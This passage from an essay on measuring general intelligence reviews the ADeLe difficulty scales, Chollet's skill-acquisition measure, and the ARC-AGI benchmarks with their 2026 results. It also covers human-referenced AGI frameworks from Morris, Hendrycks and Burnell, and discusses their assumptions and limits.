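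An examiner might therefore want a different order of difficulty for each kind of mind, but this could excuse any failure. If an agent either passes or fails each task, someone can always list the tasks it passed before the tasks it failed, call this the order of difficulty and declare the agent fully general. An order of difficulty needs evidence beyond the results it is supposed to explain. One good test is whether it predicts how the agent will do on new tasks.

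### Eighteen scales instead of one

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used prediction to test a set of difficulty scales for AI. They describe ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. It contains 16,108 questions from 20 existing AI benchmarks, each rated for 18 kinds of demand. A rating of 0 means that the question makes no demand of that kind, and the top rating is "5+".

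Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. These two matter because an examiner can make a test harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten simple sums are harder than one if a single mistake counts as failure, but they require no more skill at arithmetic.

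Psychologists test children's understanding of false beliefs with a story in which Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. A language model, GPT-4o, rated all the questions. Five of the researchers rated samples by hand as a check, and their ratings agreed well with the model's.

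Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against the ratings on each scale. For each scale, they used only questions that rated no higher on any other scale, to isolate that kind of demand. A model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, preprint). If the test contained 500 copies of each level 5 question, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be about 4.3.

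The scales can explain results that seem contradictory. One DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on a set of school-level mathematics problems and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems, although both sets supposedly tested mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in the relevant kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical school problem required levels between 0 and 2, while a typical olympiad problem required about 4 and sometimes 5.

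The ratings also predicted which questions a model would get right. Zhou and colleagues scored each prediction method by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The ratings scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on new ones, at 0.79. This is good evidence that the ratings capture much of what made questions hard for these models. However, the models are now old, with OpenAI's o1 among the strongest, and Zhou and colleagues say the battery has very few questions at level 5 or above.

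ADeLe's ability profiles show where a model is uneven, but ADeLe does not give a score for generality. Larger models, for instance, had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and at understanding other minds. Calling a profile even or uneven assumes that level 4 in logic is comparable with level 4 in history. Zhou and colleagues make the scales comparable by relating each level to the share of people who can answer its questions. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can answer a level 2 question, one in a hundred a level 3 question and one in a thousand a level 4 question. They based this partly on how many people reach each stage of education.

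An even profile is therefore one whose abilities are about equally rare among humans. Recognising a friend's face would rate very low on such a scale because nearly everyone can do it. Finding a fish by echolocation would be above the top of the scale, although dolphins do it routinely. Relying on human rarity does little harm in a test of language models on written questions, which is all that ADeLe covers so far, but it would matter a great deal in a comparison of species.

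ADeLe also assumes that success falls as difficulty rises, which the 2021 measure was designed to check. Zhou and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each model's results and make it fall by giving half the weight to an artificial point where success is zero at level 20. If a model failed easy questions and solved hard ones, like agent C, this pattern would appear in the unfitted success rates but not in the fitted curve.

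Another assumption is that a question makes the same demands on everyone. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the same ratings to study what AI systems tend to do, describes demands as what a fully competent solver needs to answer correctly. But one competent solver may work out the answer to a logic puzzle while another remembers it, so the puzzle tests reasoning in one and memory in the other. The scale for how unusual a question is should help identify such cases, since a model is less likely to have seen an unusual question before.

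The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that a moderate number of basic capabilities may underlie all cognitive tasks, and that humans, other animals and machines may all have them to different degrees. If so, a profile of those capabilities could describe the breadth of any mind. But 15 language models are a weak test of this idea, because they all learned from human writing and answered questions that humans wrote. The evidence would be much stronger if the same scales could also predict how other animals perform, such as which smells a rat will forget.

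## Speed of learning new tasks

An agent may succeed at a hard task because it worked out what to do, or because it had already practised it a million times. It gets the same score either way on a measure based on difficulty. Some researchers would rather measure how fast an agent learns, since a quick learner can take on tasks that nobody prepared it for. The AI researcher Yann LeCun would replace generality with adaptability.

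In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of two drivers, Alice knows only the routes she has memorised, but Beth knows the map and can find her way to new places. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* points out that Beth's knowledge would also help her avoid rush-hour traffic, or even design streets for another town.

### Buying skill

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this inference fails for machines, because their developers can produce skill at a single task by building in knowledge of it, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying more training data. For example, a program could store a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and look up the one most like the situation it faces. With enough stored situations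 it could play very well, but it would be no better at learning anything else.

OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to win. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first attempt.

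### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks:

$$I=\underset{T\in\text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks on which the examiner compares systems. For each task T, θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and ω is how much the examiner values reaching it. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p is the probability of that course, so a system loses credit if it reaches that level only some of the time.

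In this fraction, the solution to a task is the shortest program that performs it well enough. Prior knowledge, P, is the share of the solution that the system has before training. Experience, E, is the useful information the system receives during training, relative to the length of the solution. Repeated information counts only if the system failed to absorb it earlier, so a slow learner has a higher E. Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of the solution found in neither the system's prior knowledge nor the simplest rule that works in training.

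Suppose a program has to label numbers. In training, −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", which fits the simple rule that positive numbers are true. The test includes −0.1, which should be labelled "true", so the simple rule fails. A program that stored both training examples and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed, but it would be longer. If the simplest rule that fits the training examples were always good enough in the test, the generalisation difficulty would be 0 and the task would add nothing to the system's score.

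Now suppose three programs learn a new card game and all reach the same standard every time. If θ and ω are both 1, their scores might be:

| | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Program with most of the strategy built in | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Someone watching the programs play would see no difference between them. The slow learner scores half as much as the quick one because it needed much of the information more than once. The last program needed the least practice, but it scores lowest because it had so little left to work out.

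Marking a system down for what it already knows makes sense when measuring intelligence as Chollet defines it, but less sense when measuring generality, because broad knowledge is a large part of what lets an agent handle many kinds of task. With such a penalty, an experienced sailor who masters an unfamiliar boat in an hour could score below a novice who takes a week.

Chollet's rules for a fair comparison also separate speed from breadth, because they require tasks that both systems can learn. If researchers compared people with dolphins under these rules, they would have to leave out writing essays and finding fish by echolocation. They could discover which species learns the shared tasks faster, but abilities unique to either species would not count.

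Like universal intelligence, these scores rely on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly and they depend on the choice of reference machine. Chollet also concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be "generally impractical". He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, and designed a test for such comparisons.

### Puzzles built on core knowledge

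Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a test of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured squares on grids of up to 30 by 30. Each puzzle has about three examples of a grid before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right within three tries.

In one puzzle, the grid contains a red shape and a blue shape, and the red shape moves towards the blue one until they touch. Suppose it moves three squares right in one example. The rule could be "move three squares right" or "move until you touch the blue shape". A second example, in which the red shape moves two squares down and stops against the blue one, rules out the first rule.

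People solving this puzzle have to treat a patch of red squares as one object, expect it to stay the same object when it moves, and notice when it touches another. Some psychologists think these assumptions are part of "core knowledge", which people are born with. Chollet lists four kinds of core knowledge: objects and simple physics, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry, such as the difference between inside and outside. He excludes language, pictures of real things and learned symbols such as arrows. Ordinary IQ tests also assume prior knowledge, but their designers don't list it.

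Core knowledge is less human-centred than school knowledge, since Chollet thinks many other species, especially primates, share most of it. But he admits that psychologists haven't settled what it contains or whether his puzzles capture it. The list has already changed, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which describes the newest version of the test, lists gravity and momentum but not numbers.

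### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but used rules with more steps. People took about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about five minutes for one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Both versions give everyone the same few examples and record only who succeeds, so neither measures the speed of learning directly. Chollet suggested in 2019 that it would be better to let test-takers experiment and score them by how much feedback they needed.

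ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, does something similar with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Nothing happens between moves, so fast reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

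For each level, the score depends on how many moves the player makes compared with a human baseline:

$$\text{score}=\left(\frac{\text{moves in the human baseline}}{\text{moves the player makes}}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 moves, a player who takes 20 scores 25%. One who takes 50 scores 4%, and testers stop an AI system at that point. Later levels count for more, and a player can't make up for unfinished levels by being unusually efficient on others.

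The designers also had to decide when two games were different enough to count separately. They rejected a pair if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This is a rare attempt at a practical answer to the grain problem, but the rule is very weak. A program that plays both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either one. So if the separate programs are already as short as possible, the rule rejects a pair only when one program is the shortest possible for both games.

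### Scores in late 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows Claude Opus 5 reaching 30% in July 2026 and GPT-6 reaching 99.95% in September. By late November, the leading models had almost perfect scores on two of the three versions:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
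| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| People | At least one of three testers solved each puzzle | At least two people solved each puzzle | At least two of ten testers finished each game |

The human results are not averages, so they don't show how a typical person would score. For ARC-AGI-2, the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* quotes an average success rate of 75% among people who tried each puzzle, but adds that this figure apparently mostly reflects the large public set of puzzles.

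ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one version of GPT-6 used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of game levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to use fewer moves even after AI systems learned to finish the games. The model kept compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next, so it was evidently working out the rules, not just trying moves at random.

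People were much cheaper than the 99.9% run, which cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Even if only two out of ten people finished a game, that comes to about $70 per success. Most of that money paid for the testers' time, since the energy a brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

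The AI scores also depend heavily on the test conditions. In the standard set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%. It reached 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2's perfect score also used this second kind of set-up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that similar changes had tripled an older model's scores.

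According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to all users and not developed for the test. This seems right, since people would also learn slowly if they forgot everything after each move except what they had written down. But the lower score is still informative about how well the model decides what to remember.

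Learning from examples and learning by exploration may be partly separate abilities. Inkling 2 Small, a model released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which tests learning from examples, and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning by exploration. The steep scoring rule and the set-up could explain some of this gap, but the gap suggests that quick learning in one format is a poor predictor of quick learning in another.

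### Only tasks that people can learn

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tested candidate games on 486 members of the public and considered a game for the test only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they dropped or revised games that were too difficult. This ensures that every task is possible, but it also removes any task that people could not learn but another kind of mind might learn easily. Chollet notes that people effectively cannot solve four-dimensional spatial puzzles. An agent that learned such puzzles as fast as people learn two-dimensional ones would get no credit for it.

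Forum user momom2 argues in *momom2's shortform* that the scoring guarantees high human scores and hides superhuman performance. The claim about human scores is partly correct. The human baseline is the number of moves taken by a middling finisher, such as the third fastest of five, and people who never finished the level don't affect it. "Humans score 100%" therefore means that some people can finish every game, but doesn't show how most people would do. The scoring does hide superhuman performance, because a player's total can't exceed 100%, however few moves the player needs. But momom2 goes too far in calling the score close to a test of whether a system matches the best human, since the baseline isn't the best human's result and slower players get some credit.

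The very low scores in March 2026 are also hard to interpret because of how the games were selected. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says the tests measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence, and it designs new versions as AI improves. It therefore looks for tasks that people still learn more easily than machines do. A score below 1% on such tasks shows that a gap exists but is a poor estimate of how well a system learns in general.

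ARC Prize does not regard the near-perfect scores as proof of human-level general intelligence, and it is already considering tests of open-ended innovation. The Foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof, although its position could now look like a reaction to humans no longer coming top. Its main reason is good and would hold even if people had won. The games are small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal, so they leave out much of what makes the real world hard to learn about.

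### When learning begins

Counting a player's moves measures its experience of a game, but not what it knew beforehand. ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula has no equivalent of P to account for this prior knowledge. Its designers instead rely on the games being new to everyone and needing only core knowledge.

That assumption had already failed for the earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a model from 2025, used the correct number-to-colour code while solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although its instructions had not included the code. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had trained on similar puzzles. Developers can also have a model generate millions of such puzzles, check its own solutions and train on them, so a puzzle may be new to the model but still be a familiar kind of task.

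To make this harder for ARC-AGI-3, the designers published only 25 games and kept private another 110 with different and harder rules. They also worried about developers' knowledge of the games. Researchers at Duke University wrote software to help a model manage its history and run code. On a version of one game, the software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1%, but on another the score stayed at 0. The model could evidently play the first game with the right strategy, but the people who designed the software deserve some of the credit.

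The same difficulty arises with systems built for the ARC Prize competition. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on a single graphics processor, without internet access. It tests guesses about a game by making a few moves at a time, and records which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. It therefore learns during a game without changing its underlying model. But Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so the score also reflects what people learned while building the system.

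Prior knowledge is easier to inspect when people write it down. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program that uses hand-written rules for core knowledge and no neural network. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for $0.000035 each. It scored far below the best models, but people can read the knowledge it started with. Nobody can list everything a large trained network has learned, or work out how much of it helps with a particular game.

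The comparison between people and models also depends on when the examiner starts counting experience. GPT-6 Astra learned faster than the people in the baseline when counting began at the first move of a game, but it had already been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The people also brought earlier learning, since they were adults with years of experience with screens, buttons and puzzles designed by other people. Counting from the first move for both is convenient, but it treats all this earlier learning as prior knowledge and leaves it out of the score.

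Starting at birth would not solve the problem, because evolution has also prepared people for some tasks. Chollet thinks evolution can't have supplied a vast amount of specifically human knowledge, since genes change slowly and can record only facts that stay true for a long time. But P depends on how much of a solution the system already has, and a little knowledge can provide much of a solution. Someone who understands objects and contact can state the rule about the red and blue shapes in one short sentence, while an agent without these ideas would have to discover them first. Because the designers built the puzzles from core knowledge, people start with much of each solution.

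### Chollet's case for a human scope

Chollet uses "generality" for the ability to handle new tasks across the range of human experience. He says that this is "general" only in a limited sense, because human minds are specialised too. He argues that any measure of intelligence needs a scope and that human tasks are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present, so he considers a human frame of reference "not only legitimate, it is necessary". He also wants test designers to state what prior knowledge they assume, since hidden assumptions can give people or machines an unfair advantage.

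Chollet is right that an explicit scope is better than a hidden one, because people can dispute his list of core knowledge or point out that a game requires knowledge the list omits. In the measure of universal intelligence, the choice of reference machine can favour some agents just as strongly, but few readers could tell which ones by looking at the machine. The same argument for openness applies to test batteries based on human faculties.

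But Chollet's claim that only human tasks can be assessed is too strong. Researchers can test a rat's memory for smells or a nutcracker's memory for places, even though people would do badly at the same tasks. His formula doesn't require a human scope, because the examiner chooses the tasks and their values. Someone studying nutcrackers could give most weight to remembering places and count how many trials birds and people need to learn each task. The birds might score higher than people, though people would probably still do better on ARC-AGI. Both rankings could be correct, because each would cover a different scope of tasks.

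## Human abilities as the yardstick for AI systems

Other researchers share Chollet's wish for a human frame of reference. Shane Legg, who had tried with Hutter to define intelligence without one, later helped write two frameworks at Google DeepMind that compare AI systems with people. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors have proposed another, based on the psychology behind IQ tests.

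All three frameworks concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that did not always imply a comparison with humans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain. Legg coined it independently in 2001 for the title of a book. The book described AGI systems as having some self-understanding and self-control, solving varied and complex problems, and learning to solve new ones, but did not say that they had to match people.

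### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates a system separately for generality and performance. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* illustrates the difference. A bad chess program is narrow and weak, Deep Blue was narrow and strong, and the early language model GPT-2 was perhaps general and weak.

Performance has six levels. Level 0 is no AI, and level 1 is "emerging". A "competent" system, at level 2, performs as well as the median skilled adult. An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. A "superhuman" system, at level 5, outperforms everyone. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Morris and colleagues rated AlphaGo as virtuoso narrow AI and the general-purpose systems of about 2024 as only emerging AGI.

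A narrow AI system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Many systems fall in between, so *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle category, "broad", for those that handle complex tasks in several fields.

A general system reaches a level by meeting that level's standard on most tasks, so it can still be weak at many others. For example, a system that outperforms 99% of skilled adults at six tasks out of ten reaches the virtuoso level, even if it outperforms only 10% of them at the other four.

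In another way the standard is higher than it sounds. To be fair, an AI's translations should be compared with those of people who can translate, and its tax advice with that of people who know tax law. Nobody matches the median translator, tax lawyer, chemist and accountant all at once, so even a "competent" AGI would have a wider range of skills than any one person.

### Ten abilities from IQ tests

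*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes the abilities such a system needs from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to a century of mental tests. The theory puts general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

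Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, and scored two language models:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
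| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
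| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only the same two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) relied on their scores.

Aguilera Briones praises the definition for specifying exactly which people it compares AI with. But a typical well-educated adult would probably score well below 100%. The tasks include describing the role of Iran's Guardian Council and discussing a pose used in Greek sculpture. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents mastery of everything tested, not just a college degree. They report no human scores for the whole set of tasks, so GPT-5's score of 57% of the available points doesn't show how far it was behind an ordinary graduate.

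The choice of abilities also affects the total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch, awareness of one's own movements, and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues leave these four out because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs. If they had added them with equal weight, and GPT-5 had scored zero on each, its total would have fallen from 57% to 41%. Their reason for leaving out touch could also apply to sight and hearing, which they include.

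### When the weakest ability sets the score

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. But in their total score, ten points for mathematics can make up for none in memory. They acknowledge this problem and recommend publishing a system's full profile of scores along with its total.

Fourati wanted a total that falls when a profile is uneven. To show how much one weakness could matter, he imagined a successor to GPT-5 with the same scores except for long-term memory storage, which rises from 0 to 30%. The table applies three rules to the current scores, using his convention for zeros in the geometric mean. (His own figures for GPT-5 are a point higher, because he started from a total of 58%.)

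| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with some memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 15% | 54% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The improvement in memory adds three points under the plain average, but it accounts for most of the score under the geometric mean. Fourati prefers a compromise that averages the results of many rules, from the plain average to the much stricter harmonic mean. This method gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

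He supports the compromise by noting that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, since a single puzzle test need not give the same figure as a measure of ten abilities, and some other test would put GPT-5 close to a different total.

Scores under strict rules also depend heavily on how finely an examiner divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but that figure combines full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds with half marks for induction and none for adapting to unstated rules. When Fourati took the geometric mean of those five skills, the reasoning score fell to 5%, or to 19% with Hendrycks and colleagues' weights. Almost anyone would score close to zero on some skill if the list were long enough. A blind person would score close to zero for visual processing even on the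 short list, but that would not show that blind people lack general intelligence.

The case for treating memory differently is that many other abilities depend on it. A system that can't store what it learns has to start again with every task. Developers work around this by giving a model very long texts to refer to, including notes on its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They also argue that these are expensive and would fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The second argument is stronger, because a system that uses notes to recall last week's conversation can still use what it learned. If notes are not enough for longer tasks, testing the system on those tasks will show this.

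### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can accomplish, not how it does it, and would test it together with its built-in tools. This can blur what a test measures, since a system that looks up a date online shows that it can search, not that it remembers the date. They suggest deciding such cases test by test, and giving people the same tools when comparing them with a system.

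Their framework, published in March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties. The last two combine several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing information from the senses |
| Generation | Producing speech, text, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing information and retrieving it later |
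| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thought processes |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching between ideas |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular fields |
| Social cognition | Understanding social situations and responding appropriately |

Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier measures, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. They propose testing AI systems and people on the same tasks under the same conditions, using a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree. For each faculty, an examiner would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. They also want the tasks to be private, so that developers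 can't train on them, and to vary in format and difficulty.

Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* shows profiles only for hypothetical systems. Suitable tests did not exist for every faculty, so the paper announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests. The contest covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

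Burnell and colleagues require the people in their human sample to have a secondary education because many real-world tasks depend on schooling, but this excludes a large share of the world's adults. Including them would probably raise a system's percentile on anything taught at school, even if the system stayed the same.

A system that beats the human median on all ten faculties may also fail to match most people on all ten at once. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as matching at least half the sample, but this is only guaranteed for each faculty separately. If the scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten, and the same share would be below it on all ten. A system just above every median would therefore match only about one person in 11 on everything. A system at the 99th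 percentile on every faculty would match at least 90% of people on everything, since at most 1% could beat it on each of the ten.

### An uneven profile

By late 2026, AI systems could do mathematics that generations of experts could not, but they still made mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions two computer-checked results: OpenAI's progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

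Kelly and colleagues looked for failures on much simpler tasks. Their test has 544 questions, many about pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and all versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four unrelated questions all right only 89% of the time, and people would lose marks under such a rule too. But the mistakes were concentrated in visual perception, which was involved in 73% of all wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less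 with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols.

The test probably makes models look more uneven than a random selection of easy tasks would, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in trials and the failure would seem absurd to people. The results are good evidence that models still fail in surprising ways, but not of how often they do so in ordinary use.

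A list of everything that AI has achieved may describe several systems, and so be broader than the abilities of any one of them. For example, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's public model at the time. Astra helped to verify the result.

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest section of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. This doesn't necessarily mean the model was better at mathematics than at automation, because the tests may differ in difficulty. Converting the scores to human percentiles would put them on a common scale.

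But percentiles can exaggerate unevenness. Suppose 99% of people recognise at least 19 faces out of 20, and 99% solve none of 20 olympiad problems. A system that recognises 18 faces and solves one problem would be at or below the 1st percentile for faces and at the 99th for mathematics. These scores would suggest that it is exceptional at mathematics and very poor at recognising people, although it recognised 90% of the faces and solved only 5% of the problems. Percentiles magnify small differences in skills that nearly everyone has, such as seeing and moving.

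The uneven profile helps explain why experts disagreed when GPT-6 Astra came out. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*) that he was confident there were trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but it would be weak evidence that Astra's abilities are narrow, since Astra can also do many things that no eight-year-old can.

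### The case for comparing AI with people

Psychologists know far more about human abilities than about those of any other species. They have spent a century writing mental tests and finding out which ones are reliable and what they predict. Krakauer was surprised that AI researchers had debated general intelligence largely without drawing on this work. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. People who study apes or crows might dispute that, but they have far less data on those animals.

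Comparing AI systems with people is also useful in practice, because people designed most workplaces, websites and instructions for other people. A system that lacks a common human ability is likely to have trouble with some of them. Burnell and colleagues expect a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties they list to prevent a system from doing some real-world tasks that most people can do. For example, a system that cannot plan would struggle with long projects.

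This is at least as good a reason to test systems on the work itself as to test their faculties. Burnell and colleagues recommend trying out a system on the actual job before relying on it, and say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. But a test based on work has to specify which work counts. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most "economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance expert, told Information Age that this definition includes a value judgement.

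Human comparisons are also fairly easy to check. Anyone who doubts that a task is possible, or that the instructions are clear, can ask some people to try it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks that readers can give to a system and grade themselves. Few readers could check a universal intelligence score themselves, because it depends on a choice of reference machine and on environments that may make no sense to them.

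### Abilities that earn no credit

A human yardstick also has an upper limit. GPT-5 got all ten points for mathematics in 2025, so a model that can prove new results about the Navier–Stokes problem would get the same score. Likewise, a system that narrowly beats every person in a sample and one that beats them all easily are both at the top of a percentile scale. This doesn't matter if the only question is whether a system has reached human level, but it makes the scores much less useful for comparing systems that have passed that level in different ways.

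AI systems get no credit for abilities that have no human equivalent. Burnell and colleagues give two existing examples: perceiving the world by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and generating images directly. They are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that do not fit neatly into their framework's ten faculties, and they want later versions to include these abilities.

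Burnell and colleagues list "text perception" as a separate ability, although they accept that it is not a fundamental human one. People take in writing through another sense, usually sight or, with braille, touch, whereas language models receive text directly as a series of coded chunks. The researchers suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it, so a model gets credit for understanding without having to see the page, but is still held to a human standard.

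Burnell and colleagues also mention smell, touch and the perception of temperature, which could help a system that cooks or works in a factory. They leave these senses out of the detailed framework for now because nobody knows how much they matter for intelligence. It would be hard even to define good performance for senses that no human has, because there would be no human scores for comparison.

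### Whether human categories fit machines

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory groups abilities partly by how people's scores vary together. Someone who can remember a long list of words can usually remember a fairly long list of sounds too, so it makes sense to speak of that person's working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for GPT-5 do not follow this pattern. For working memory, GPT-5 got full marks with text, half marks for combining different kinds of information, a quarter with images, and none with sound. In auditory processing, it got full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm or for judging music.

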